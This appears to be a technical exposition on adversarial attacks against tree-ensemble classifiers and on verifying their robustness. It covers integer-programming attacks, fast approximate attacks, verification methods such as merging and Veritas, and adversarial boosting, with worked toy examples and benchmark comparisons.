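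The difficulty comes from having several trees that each test several features. For ensembles of stumps, which are trees with a single test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that the difficulty does depend on the distance. The best attack is easy to compute under L-infinity, where the attacker can choose the best value for each feature separately, and under L0, where the attacker changes the features that lower the score most. Under L1 and L2, the attacker has to divide a limited total change among features that need changes of different sizes, which makes the problem NP-complete.

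For example, suppose that crossing three thresholds lowers the score by 6, 5 and 5 respectively, and requires changes of 3, 2 and 2. With an L1 budget of 4, the best attack crosses the second and third thresholds, even though the first gives the largest single drop. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit, and Wang and colleagues based their proof on it. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) similarly shows that ruling out L0, L1 or L2 attacks is NP-hard even for boosted trees whose thresholds are restricted to make verification easier.

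None of these results shows that attacking a typical ensemble is slow. No one knows whether P equals NP, and so whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms. Even if they don't, solvers may work well on the cases people care about, as Lance Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity.

NP-completeness does not imply any particular running time either. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) makes the stronger claim that finding the exact solution requires exponential time in general. Such claims usually rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The proof by Kantchelian and colleagues did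 not use the hypothesis, so it is unaffected.

### The integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues find the smallest attack by expressing the problem as a mixed integer linear program, which minimises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints and requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. The program's size grows only in proportion to the ensemble's, and a general-purpose solver can solve it. Kantchelian's doctoral thesis, *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines*, presents this as the first exact automatic attack on tree ensembles. *Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (2017), a work in operations research, uses a closely related program to find the input with the best predicted outcome. Both programs have variables for split points and leaves.

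Here is the toy tree again, with the program's variables added:

```
p0:  x0 < 2 ?
  yes:  p1:  x0 < 1 ?
          yes:  l1   (-2)
          no:   l2   (+1)
  no:   p2:  x1 < 1 ?
          yes:  l3   (-1)
          no:   l4   (+2)
```

(The caption of the original figure gives the third leaf the value +1, but the program in the paper uses −1. The smallest attack is the same either way.)

Each threshold has a variable $p$, which is 1 if the altered input $x'$ passes the test and 0 if it fails. If several trees contain the same test, they share one variable. Not every combination of values makes sense, because an input with $x_0 < 1$ also has $x_0 < 2$. The program rules out the contradiction with

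$$p_1 \le p_0.$$

A feature with $K$ thresholds needs $K - 1$ such inequalities, one for each neighbouring pair. They reduce the $2^K$ possible settings to $K + 1$, one for each interval the thresholds create.

Each leaf has a variable $l$ between 0 and 1, which should equal 1 for the leaf that $x'$ reaches and 0 for the others. Four constraints tie the leaves to the tests:

$$
\begin{aligned}
l_1 + l_2 + l_3 + l_4 &= 1 \\
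l_1 + l_2 = p_0 &= 1 - (l_3 + l_4) \\
l_1 \le p_1 &\le 1 - l_2 \\
l_3 \le p_2 &\le 1 - l_4
\end{aligned}
$$

The first constraint makes the leaf variables of a tree add up to 1. The second covers the test at the root, which every input reaches. If $p_0 = 1$, the active leaf is one of the two on the left. The last two cover the lower tests and are inequalities because an input might not reach a lower test, in which case its result must be free to take either value.

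For instance, if $p_0 = 1$ and $p_1 = 0$, the second constraint sets $l_3$ and $l_4$ to 0, the third sets $l_1$ to 0, and the first leaves $l_2 = 1$. The leaf variables are therefore whole numbers whenever the threshold variables are. This means the program can treat the leaf variables as continuous, so the solver has fewer whole-number choices to explore.

The original input has a negative score, so a successful attack has to satisfy

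$$-2l_1 + l_2 - l_3 + 2l_4 \ge 0.$$

For an ensemble, this sum runs over the leaves of all the trees. Only the sum and the shared features connect the trees to one another. The constraint counts a score of exactly zero as a successful attack.

The last part is the objective, which has to express the size of the change in terms of the threshold variables. The original $x_0$ is 0, so keeping it below 1 requires no change, moving it into the interval from 1 to 2 requires a change of 1, and moving it to 2 or above requires a change of 2. The squared changes are 0, 1 and 4, which are the values of $4 - 3p_0 - p_1$ in the three intervals. The original $x_1$ is 3, so moving it below 1 requires a change of 2, and its squared change is $4p_2$. The other distances can be expressed the same way.

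| Distance | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|
| L0 | $1 - p_1 + p_2$ |
| L1 | $2 - p_0 - p_1 + 2p_2$ |
| L2, squared | $4 - 3p_0 - p_1 + 4p_2$ |
| L-infinity | $b$, where $2 - p_0 - p_1 \le b$ and $2p_2 \le b$ |

The L2 objective is linear even though it measures squared distance, because the attacker computes the squares beforehand as constants. L-infinity needs one extra variable, $b$, which must be at least as large as the change to every feature. An input that has to fall below a threshold cannot equal it, so Kantchelian and colleagues move the input 0.0001 past the threshold.

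### Solving the toy tree

The toy program has only six consistent settings of the threshold variables, few enough to list.

| $p_0, p_1, p_2$ | Leaf value | L0 | L1 | Squared L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | +1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0 | +2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

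The label constraint rules out the rows with negative leaf values. Raising $x_0$ from 0 to 1, into the second leaf, achieves the minimum of 1 under every distance. Under L0, raising $x_0$ to 2 is equally good because it also changes one feature.

A solver cannot list every setting of a large ensemble's variables, so it uses branch and bound. It first lets the threshold variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the true minimum. For squared L2 in the toy tree, this bound is 2/3, with $p_0 = 1$ and $p_1 = 1/3$. The solver then splits the problem on the fractional variable. If $p_1 = 1$, the input must reach the first leaf and the label cannot change, so this branch contains no attack. If $p_1 = 0$, the objective is at least $4 - 3 = 1$, and the second leaf attains it, which proves that no smaller attack exists. On large ensembles, the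 solver can discard large numbers of combinations this way without examining them.

The second tree from the earlier example outputs +1 if $x_1 < 2.5$ and −1.5 otherwise. Adding it to the program takes one threshold variable, $p_3$, and two leaf variables, $l_5$ and $l_6$, with

$$p_2 \le p_3, \qquad l_5 = p_3 = 1 - l_6, \qquad -2l_1 + l_2 - l_3 + 2l_4 + l_5 - 1.5\,l_6 \ge 0.$$

The L0 objective becomes $1 - p_1 + p_3$, and the squared L2 objective becomes $4 - 3p_0 - p_1 + 3.75p_2 + 0.25p_3$. The solutions are the two attacks from the earlier example. The L0 minimum is 1, with all four threshold variables at 0, which means raising $x_0$ to 2. The squared L2 minimum is 1.25, with $p_0 = p_3 = 1$ and the other two at 0, which means raising $x_0$ to 1 and lowering $x_1$ to just under 2.5.

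The program can also model what a real attacker can do. Weights in the L0 objective can make changes to some features count more than changes to others. If $K$ binary features record which of $K$ categories an item belongs to, exactly one of them must be 1, so $K - 1$ of the tests "$x_i < 0.5$" must be true. Requiring the matching threshold variables to sum to $K - 1$ prevents the solver from returning an item that belongs to two categories or to none.

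### How long an exact attack takes

The solver's speed varies widely. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 375 seconds per image on a boosted digit classifier with 200 trees for each of the ten digits. Chen and colleagues report about ten minutes for a model with 200 trees trained to resist attack. Kantchelian and colleagues ran the solver on a boosted model they had hardened, and the search had not finished after a day on a six-core machine.

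These times are acceptable for testing a finished model on a hundred inputs but far too long for generating millions of attacks during training, so Kantchelian and colleagues built a faster approximate attack for that purpose. A solver that runs out of time still returns the best attack found so far and a lower bound on the distance of any attack. The smallest attack's distance lies between that bound and the distance of the best attack found.

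Newer work suggests that the approach can handle fairly large models. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adapts the program to search for "glitches", where the output flips and then flips back as one feature rises. For example, an admissions model with a glitch might reject applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. Finding glitches is NP-complete even with trees of depth 4, but their tool solved most cases within about an hour and a half for ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8.

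### Seven models on handwritten digits

Kantchelian and colleagues used their program to compare the fragility of tree ensembles with that of other classifiers. Each model had to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in the MNIST collection, with 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images. The attacker could change any of the 784 pixels to any brightness between 0 and 1. The researchers wanted the best version of each type of model, so they tuned the settings directly on the test set, which makes the error rates slightly optimistic.

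| Model | Main settings | Test error | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | $C = 0.5$ | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | $C = 0.2$ | 1.5% | exact |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 1,000 trees of depth 4 | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest | 80 trees, depth up to 22 | 0.20% | exact |
| Convex polytope machine | 30 linear classifiers per digit | 0.20% | exact |
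| Neural network | three hidden layers | 0.25% | best-effort |
| RBF SVM | $\gamma = 0.04$, $C = 1$ | 0.25% | best-effort |

The convex polytope machine gives each of the two digits the score of its highest-scoring linear classifier, then compares the two scores. Like a tree ensemble, it can be written as an integer program. The five nonlinear models are almost equally accurate, since error rates of 0.20% and 0.25% differ by a single test image. Kantchelian and colleagues attacked 100 test images that every model classified correctly, so the results do not depend on differences in accuracy.

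Boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest to evade under all four distances, and negligible L1 or L2 changes were enough. Both linear models made about six times as many errors on unaltered images, yet were harder to attack, so high accuracy on ordinary data does not show that a model is robust. The result also weakens Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that neural networks have adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models, because boosted trees are extremely nonlinear and were easier to evade than the linear models.

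The trees are probably fragile partly because they have so many thresholds. A tree of depth 4 has up to 15, so the boosted model could have up to 15,000, or about 19 per pixel on average. A slight change to many pixels can cross many thresholds at once, and ordinary training does nothing to keep the thresholds away from the data.

Logistic regression was considerably more fragile with an L1 penalty than with an L2 penalty. Kantchelian and colleagues attribute this to its sparse weights, which is consistent with the dual-norm rule for sparse attacks. By the same rule, the L1 penalty should be the better choice against L-infinity attacks.

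The distances for the neural network and the RBF SVM may be too high, because the attacks on those models were best-effort and could miss the smallest perturbation. The attacks were projected gradient descent under L1, L2 and L-infinity, and a search that changes one pixel at a time under L0.

Results on trees suggest how large such errors can be. Zhang and colleagues compared four approximate attacks with the exact L-infinity minimum on the ten-digit boosted model. Their own attack found changes about 2.1 times as large as the minimum, and the other three found changes 4, 8.4 and 13.9 times as large. An overestimate of that size could change the ranking in the benchmark. However, gradient attacks suit smooth models much better than trees, and Han and Rubinstein's simple gradient attack always succeeded against RBF SVMs with $\gamma = 0.05$, close to the value here. The RBF SVM's lead is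 therefore plausible but unproven.

The same caution applies to the claim in Kantchelian's thesis that the convex polytope machine resists evasion as well as a classic neural network does. Only the neural network's distances may be too high, so the polytope machine could well be more robust.

### Exact results on other data

A model can have a small attack distance without being at fault. Chandra and colleagues checked a published boosted classifier around 2,200 test points and found 258 where a small change altered the label. In 35 of these cases, the training data contained points with different labels in the same small neighbourhood, so we should expect the label to change nearby. In 137 cases, all the nearby training points had the same label, which suggests a real defect. The other 86 cases had too few training points nearby to judge. Genuine label changes over such small distances hardly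 arise on the digits, because a negligible change doesn't turn a 2 into a 6.

Tree ensembles can also be very robust when the attacker controls only some of the features. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, ran the integer program on two detectors of network attacks, a random forest with 100 trees and an XGBoost model with 300. Each input described a network connection by 82 features. The attacker could change 42 of them, such as the size and timing of packets, but not the features that record the victim's replies. Zaro fixed an L-infinity budget and had the solver look for any change within it that avoided detection, rather than for the smallest attack. If no such change exists, the detector is provably safe on that input within the budget.

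With a budget that let the attacker roughly double a typical feature, the solver proved that at least 99.8% of malicious connections could not evade the random forest. For XGBoost, the figure rounded to 100%. With a budget that allowed a fivefold change, these lower bounds were 98.8% for the random forest and 99.3% for XGBoost. Across all runs, the solver found 55 successful attacks and left 49 cases undecided.

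Zaro did not expect the trees to do so well. He suggests that many of their tests use features the attacker could not change, but he did not check this. The explanation fits the contrast with the digits, where the attacker could change every pixel, and the defeat of the phishing detector by a random search that could change every feature.

Zaro's data split probably helped as well. Connections from the same attack session could appear in both the training and test sets, so many test inputs closely resembled training inputs. When he trained on earlier connections and tested on later ones, using best-effort attacks and the smaller budget, detection under attack fell from 99.8% to 98.5% for the random forest and to 98.2% for XGBoost.

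## Faster attacks and proofs of robustness for tree ensembles

The integer program is too slow to attack or check thousands of inputs. Faster attacks give an upper bound on the smallest attack distance and faster verifiers give a lower bound, so running both on the same input narrows down the true distance.

### The best single-feature change

Kantchelian and colleagues supplemented their integer program with a fast attack for L0. If the input has a negative score, the attack repeatedly makes the single-feature change that raises the score most, until the label flips.

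Kantchelian and colleagues find the best change to a single feature with a method they call symbolic prediction. It makes one pass down each tree, following only the branches that an input could take if it differed from the original in at most one feature. At each leaf it reaches, it records which feature has to change, the range the new value must fall in, and the effect on the tree's output. This is faster than running the whole model again for each threshold in the ensemble. With 1,000 trees of depth 4, that would take up to 15,000 runs of 4,000 tests each, or 60 million tests.

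For the two-tree ensemble from the introduction and the input (0, 3), which has a score of −3.5, the record is:

| Tree | Feature to change | New value | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $x_0$ | from 1 to below 2 | +3 |
| First | $x_0$ | 2 or more | +4 |
| Second | $x_1$ | below 2.5 | +2.5 |

The first tree's leaf with value −1 is missing because reaching it requires changing both features. The best change is to raise $x_0$ to 2, which brings the score to 0.5 and flips the label. When several trees test the same feature, the attack sorts the ends of the recorded ranges and adds up the effects wherever the ranges overlap.

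If $|f|$ is the number of tests in the ensemble and $|T|$ the number of trees, the obvious method takes time proportional to $|f|\,|T| \log(|f|/|T|)$ and symbolic prediction takes time proportional to $|f| \log |f|$. Both running times are polynomial, so Kantchelian and colleagues are wrong to call the speedup "an exponential improvement". The saving is at most about a factor of $|T|$. In the example above it is about 280, ignoring constant factors, which is still enough to make the attack usable during training.

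Each step of the attack makes the best possible single change, but the whole sequence may be far from the best attack. Suppose a tree outputs +1 only if $x_0$ and $x_1$ are both at least 1, and −1 otherwise. From (0, 0), no single change raises the score, so the attack has no basis for choosing a step, although changing both features to 1 would change the output to +1. When the attack succeeds, the exact solver can start from its result and search for a smaller perturbation.

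### Moving between neighbouring leaf combinations

The attack by Zhang and colleagues works for L1, L2 and L-infinity distances. It starts from an input that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original. An attack that takes small steps along the decision boundary often gets stuck, because the boundary of a tree ensemble is made of flat pieces and corners. The attack by Zhang and colleagues therefore moves between combinations of leaves, one from each tree. Two combinations are neighbours if they differ in only one tree. At each step, the attack moves to the neighbour with the wrong label whose box of inputs is closest to the original input. It stops when no such neighbour is closer than the current combination.

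Suppose the input is again (0, 3), distance is measured in L2, and the attack starts in the region where the first tree outputs +2 and the second outputs +1. The nearest point there has $x_0 = 2$ and $x_1$ just under 2.5, at a distance of 2.06. Switching the first tree to its +1 leaf reduces the distance to 1.12 and keeps the wrong label. The search has found the smallest L2 attack in one step.

The search can fail from a different starting point. In the region where the first tree outputs +2 and the second −1.5, the nearest point has $x_0 = 2$ and $x_1 = 3$, at a distance of 2. Switching the first tree to +1 would make the score negative again, and switching the second tree to +1 would increase the distance to 2.06. The search therefore stops at a distance of 2, almost twice the true minimum. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from 20 random points and by randomly nudging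 the final result to see whether the search can continue.

The attack is fast because it can skip most trees. Replacing a leaf helps only if the edge of that leaf's box stops the current point from moving closer to the original. On a digit model with 400 trees, the search checked about 368 neighbours per step and stopped after about 159 steps. Each step took roughly as much computation as one ordinary prediction, whereas attacks that use only the model's labels usually need hundreds of predictions per step.

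On each of nine data sets, the attack found L2 changes for random forests that were, on average, at most 7% larger than the exact minimum. Boosted trees were harder, especially on images.

### Verification as a search for overlapping boxes

The exact calculation for a single tree takes time proportional to the tree's size, regardless of the number of features. Each step down the tree narrows the permitted range of only one feature, so the verifier can update the distance instead of recomputing it. In the toy tree, the input (0, 3) starts with a squared L2 distance of 0. Taking the branch $x_0 \ge 2$ adds 4, and then taking $x_1 < 1$ adds another 4, for a total of 8.

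Chen and colleagues treat verification of an ensemble as a graph problem. Each leaf that the attacker can reach within the budget becomes a vertex, and an edge joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A combination of leaves is possible exactly when every two of them are joined, forming a clique. The verifier must then determine whether any clique with one leaf from each tree has a total value that flips the label.

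Checking pairs is enough only because the regions are boxes. If every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, all the boxes share a point, which is not always true of three circles. On each feature, one box has the highest lower limit and one, possibly the same box, has the lowest upper limit. Since these two boxes overlap, some value between those limits lies in the range of every box.

Listing all the cliques can take exponential time, so Chen and colleagues compute bounds instead. The simplest bound assumes that the attacker can push every tree to its worst reachable leaf at the same time. If the label would not change even then, the input is safe. Otherwise, the verifier divides the trees into small groups, lists the possible combinations of leaves within each group, and computes the bound again.

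An example adapted from *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) shows how merging helps. Three trees vote +1 or −1 on an input whose only relevant feature has the value 11, and the attacker can change that value by up to 2. The first tree votes −1 if the value is 10 or less, the second if it is above 12, and the third if it is above 17. The simple bound assumes that the first two trees both vote −1, which gives a total of −1, so the proof fails. Merging them shows that this is impossible, because the value cannot be both 10 or less and above 12. At worst their votes cancel out and the third tree still votes +1, so the input is provably safe.

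Chen and colleagues turn these yes-or-no proofs into a lower bound on the smallest attack distance with a ten-step binary search over the budget. Zhang and colleagues attacked the same models, so the two sets of results can be compared, although the test inputs differed. The table gives average L-infinity distances for boosted trees with ordinary training, as multiples of the exact distance.

| Data | Exact solver, time | Attack, distance | Attack, time | Proven bound, distance | Proven bound, time |
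|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 23–29 s | 1.49 | 0.22 s | 0.81 | 0.59 s |
| Web spam | 28–47 s | 1.25 | 0.05 s | 0.66 | 0.40 s |
| Ten digits | 6 min | 2.07 | 0.24 s | 1.00 | 5.1 s |
| Clothing images | 15–19 min | 2.15 | 0.37 s | 0.86 | 11.8 s |
| Forest cover | 6–10 min | 1.14 | 0.04 s | 0.79 | 3.4 s |
| Particle physics | 52–68 min | 1.00 | 0.04 s | 0.79 | 1.3 s |

The attack was faster on every data set, but on images its distances were much further from the truth than the proven bounds.

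Another way to get a lower bound is to let every variable in the integer program take fractional values. On a model trained to classify the ten digits and resist attack, this took 515 seconds per image, compared with 615 for the exact solver, and gave a bound only 7% of the exact distance. Merging took 12.6 seconds per image and gave a bound 96% of the exact distance. Using merging, Chen and colleagues showed that this model classifies 78% of test images correctly under any L-infinity change of up to 0.2.

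### Searching the most promising combinations first

Merging tends to stall after a few rounds because the number of combinations multiplies each time, and most of them have no effect on the bound. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced Veritas, which builds combinations one tree at a time and always extends the most promising one. It ranks a partial combination by adding the values of the leaves chosen so far to the highest values that the remaining trees could still contribute.

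In the two-tree example with an L-infinity budget of 1, the attacker can reach the −2 and +1 leaves of the first tree and both leaves of the second. Choosing +1 in the first tree allows a total of up to 2, and choosing −2 allows at most −1. Veritas extends the +1 choice, reaches a total of 2 with the second tree, and stops without extending the −2 choice, since it cannot lead to a higher total.

The ranking never underestimates the total a partial combination can reach, so the first complete combination to reach the top of the list is the best one, and the highest total on the list is always a valid upper bound. If this bound falls below zero, the input is safe and the search can end early. Veritas can also give less weight to the trees not yet included, which favours nearly complete combinations. This produces a working attack sooner, though perhaps not the strongest one.

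Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with merging on a digit model with 50 trees per digit. Veritas reached merging's best bound faster than merging did in 98% of the calculations, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%. In 99% of cases, it proved that its final distance was the exact minimum, to the nearest grey level. The main gain on this task was speed, since Veritas's better bounds changed the final distance in only 15.5% of cases.

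Veritas can also solve problems that do not start from a particular input. These are harder because the search cannot discard leaves for being far from an input. On randomly generated problems with 25 to 500 trees, Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as merging, with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. One application was to search for words that would raise a model's forecast of a YouTube video's views. Adding "big" and "trailers" to a description with the words "live", "breaking", "news" and "war" raised the forecast a hundredfold.

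### Reusing earlier attacks

All these methods treat each input as a new problem, although attacks on the same model have a lot in common. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, generated 10,000 adversarial examples each for a digit model and a spam model. For both models, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples.

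Their method attacks up to 500 inputs to find which features change most often, and then allows changes only to those. With every other feature fixed, many of the trees' tests have a known result, so the method can remove the branches the input cannot reach. The smaller ensemble gives the same output as the full one for every change still allowed, so any attack found on it also works on the full ensemble.

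Failure to find an attack on the smaller ensemble does not prove that the full ensemble is safe, because an attack might need to change one of the fixed features. Across ten data sets, the shortcut missed an average of 6.4% of the attacks that a full search found, and 11.8% in the worst case. A defender who used it alone would therefore overestimate robust accuracy. Cascioli and colleagues also tested a mixed version that runs the full search whenever the shortcut finds no attack. This restores the guarantee for robust accuracy, but not for the smallest attack distance, because the shortcut may find an attack when a smaller one exists.

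The shortcut alone made the exact solver 2.4 to 25 times as fast, and Veritas 1.6 to 36 times as fast. The mixed version was at most about 7 times as fast as the full search, and on a few random forests it saved no time. It fell back on the full search for 22% of inputs with random forests, compared with 8% for boosted trees.

### Ensembles that are easy to verify

Calzavara and colleagues instead train ensembles that are quick to verify. In the three-tree example, verification was difficult because the thresholds at 10 and 12 were so close together. An attacker could cross either of them but not both, so attacks on the two trees interfered with each other. A large-spread ensemble prevents this by requiring any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be more than $2k$ apart, where $k$ is the attack budget. Under L1, L2 or L-infinity, a feature with value $x$ can only move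 between $x - k$ and $x + k$, so it can never cross thresholds in two different trees.

Attacks on different trees must then use different features, so they never conflict and the attacker can combine them. The verifier finds the smallest attack on each tree separately and sorts the attacks by size. Suppose five trees vote, so the attacker has to flip three. The smallest attack on each tree changes one feature, and the sizes of these changes are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 4. The best attack on the ensemble combines the three smallest. Its size is 5 under L1, 3 under L2 and 2 under L-infinity, so with a budget of 4 the input is safe only under L1.

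Apart from the sorting, this takes time proportional to the total number of nodes. This is consistent with the NP-completeness result, which is about arbitrary ensembles. The sorting step relies on every tree having one vote. In boosted trees, some leaves count more than others, and under L1 and L2 the attacker again faces a knapsack problem. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* extends the approach to boosting with methods that are efficient in practical cases, and reports accuracy comparable to that of the best ordinary models.

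Selecting suitable trees from an ordinary random forest does not work, because its trees reuse the same thresholds on the most important features. In the experiments, any two trees broke the rule on spacing between thresholds. Calzavara and colleagues therefore start with a forest several times larger than they need, add the trees with the fewest conflicts one by one, and push conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. For large ensembles, they can also divide the features into groups and train a separate set of trees on each.

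Moving thresholds away from their trained values can reduce accuracy. The table compares forests of 101 trees at the largest budget tested for each data set, with features scaled to between 0 and 1.

| Data | Budget (L-infinity) | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
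| T-shirt or dress | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Malware | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The ranges appear where the verifier for ordinary forests timed out on some inputs. There is no loss of accuracy on digits, but the loss on the two security tasks is hard to call acceptable, as Calzavara and colleagues do. The malware detector makes six times as many errors on unaltered files and is no more accurate than an ordinary forest of 25 trees. The spam filter loses nine percentage points of accuracy and gains one point of robust accuracy. The budgets are also small, since 0.015 is less than four grey levels out of 255, and a larger budget forces the thresholds even further apart.

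The large-spread verifier is clearly faster. On the digits, it decided every test image in a total of 129 seconds, using 0.03 GB of memory. SILVA, a verifier for ordinary forests, took four hours with a limit of one minute per image and left 190 of about 4,200 images undecided. Raising the limit to ten minutes still left 166 undecided.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still relies heavily on the original integer program. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, ran it with an open-source solver on random forests of 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9. Verification time grew exponentially, or at least as a high power, with both the depth and the number of trees. The faster methods for training robust forests tended to produce forests that took longer to verify, so a method that trains quickly may still be slow once verification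 is included.

Gerlach and colleagues also found a faster way to choose a budget. They looked for the change size at which attacks succeed on about 10% of the inputs that a forest classifies correctly. Beyond a certain number of trees, adding more hardly affected this size, although deeper trees often made it smaller. A forest with a tenth of the trees therefore gave a useful estimate, 10 to more than 1,000 times faster.

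Solvers can handle larger ensembles when the problem is easier. Zaro's solver left few cases undecided on 300 boosted trees, but it only had to decide whether an attack existed within a fixed budget. The largest models in this recent work, with up to 1,000 trees, were used in the search for glitches, so we can infer little from them about how long it would take to find the smallest attack on a model that size.

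Glitches help distinguish suspicious behaviour from ordinary decision boundaries. On the classifier with 258 robustness violations, Chandra and colleagues found only 34 glitches near the sampled test points, and each search took less than a second. In a breast cancer model, they found a narrow range in which the predicted risk dropped and then rose again as cell outlines became more irregular. Three oncologists confirmed that this pattern made no medical sense.

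A single tree can have a glitch if it tests the same feature twice, although Chandra and colleagues state that a glitch requires thresholds on the same feature in two different trees. In the toy tree with $x_1 = 0$, raising $x_0$ from 0 to 1 and then to 2 changes the output from −2 to +1 and then to −1. Large-spread training prevents narrow glitches that arise between trees, but it does not limit how close the thresholds within a single tree can be.

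## Training boosted trees on attacks against themselves

A defender with a fast attack on tree ensembles can run it on the training data and train on the results. Kantchelian and colleagues did this with a method they called adversarial boosting. Each new tree changes which attacks work best, so their method computes new attacks before adding each tree.

### How adversarial boosting works

Let $f$ be the ensemble built so far and $B$ the number of features the attacker may change. Each round has four steps.

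1. For every training point $x$ with label $y$, look for the most damaging copy within the budget:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_0 \le B} \; y f(x').$$

2. Add these copies to the original training data, each with the correct label.
3. Fit the next tree to the combined data and add it to the ensemble.
4. Discard the copies.

Step 1 uses the fast single-feature attack to make the score as wrong as possible within the budget, not just to flip the label. The attack is greedy, so it may not find the worst copy.

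Suppose images have three pixels, every 2 is (1, 1, 1), every 6 is (0, 0, 0), and the attacker may change one pixel. The first tree tests $x_0$ and votes +1 for a 2 or −1 for a 6. The attack turns (1, 1, 1) into (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 0), and the tree gets both copies wrong. With these copies in the data, $x_0$ no longer separates the classes, so the second tree tests another pixel, say $x_1$. The next attacks change $x_0$ or $x_1$, which leaves $x_2$ as the only reliable pixel for the third tree. The three trees decide by majority, so changing one pixel can't alter the result.

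Kantchelian and colleagues applied the method to their task of telling handwritten 2s from 6s. They set the budget at 28 pixels, the length of the image's diagonal, because changing 28 of 784 pixels is not enough to make a 2 look like a 6. Each round used the original training images plus an attacked version of each. Over 1,000 rounds the model trained on more than 11 million attacked images, but never on more than 24,000 images at a time.

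### Results on the digits

The hardened model's test error was 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the original boosted trees. The difference is one test image, so hardening did not reduce accuracy here, but it did not clearly improve it either. Kantchelian and colleagues had to raise the maximum tree depth from 4 to 6 to get an acceptable error rate, and they also halved the learning rate, which scales each tree's contribution.

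Under L0, the hardened model had the largest attack distances in the benchmark, ahead of the previous leader, the RBF SVM. Under L1, L2 and L-infinity, its attack distances were significantly smaller than those of the original boosted trees.

These distances come from best-effort searches. The exact solver could not finish within a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues started it from the fast attack's result and recorded the best attack it found within an hour.

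The distances for the original boosted trees are exact, while those reported for the hardened model are only upper bounds. Hardening therefore definitely made the model weaker under L1, L2 and L-infinity, where even the reported distances are smaller than the original model's. The improvement under L0 is less certain, because the true distances could be smaller than reported. The lead over the RBF SVM is the least certain, because it compares two sets of best-effort results.

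Another reason for caution about L0 is that the training attack also supplied the solver's starting point. A model trained against a greedy attack may learn to block that attack without becoming equally hard to evade by other means. Another hour of search reduces this risk but does not remove it. The solver's slowness is not evidence of robustness, since deeper trees generally take longer to verify.

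The abstract of Kantchelian's thesis, *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines*, says the hardened ensemble is five times less susceptible to evasion than regular tree ensembles and two times less than the convex polytope machine. The comparison with regular trees must refer to L0, given the results under the other three distances, though the abstract does not specify one. Both factors are upper estimates, because only the hardened model's distances come from a best-effort search.

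### Why hardening under L0 can weaken a model elsewhere

An L0 attacker may change only a few pixels, but can set each of them to any value. The position of a threshold makes no difference to this attacker, because moving a pixel from 0 to 0.05 and moving it from 0 to 1 each count as one change. In the three-pixel example, every value in the training data is 0 or 1, even after an attack, so any threshold between 0 and 1 fits equally well. The table gives the smallest attack distances for the input (0, 0, 0).

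| Model | Thresholds | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tree only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three trees | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| All three trees | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Adversarial boosting under L0 favours three trees over one, but it does not favour thresholds of 0.5 over 0.05. With thresholds of 0.05, the hardened model is twice as robust as the first tree under L0 but much less robust under the other distances.

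Thresholds this close to the data are common in practice. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) plots the thresholds of boosted trees trained on the same two digits. More than 80% of the pixels in these images are exactly 0 or 1, and ordinary training put many thresholds very close to those values.

Ordinary training doesn't control the thresholds either, so this explains why L0 hardening fails to help under the other distances, but not why it made the model worse. One likely reason is that the hardened model has to rely on many more pixels, and an L-infinity attacker can change all of them at once. Linear classifiers with evenly spread weights have the same weakness. The added depth may also matter. A tree of depth 6 has up to 63 tests, so the hardened model could have about 80 thresholds per pixel, roughly four times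 as many as the original, and some are likely to lie closer to any given image.

Kantchelian and colleagues did not test these explanations. Their benchmark has no ordinary boosted model with depth 6 and the lower learning rate, so it can't separate the effect of the attacked images from the effect of the new settings.

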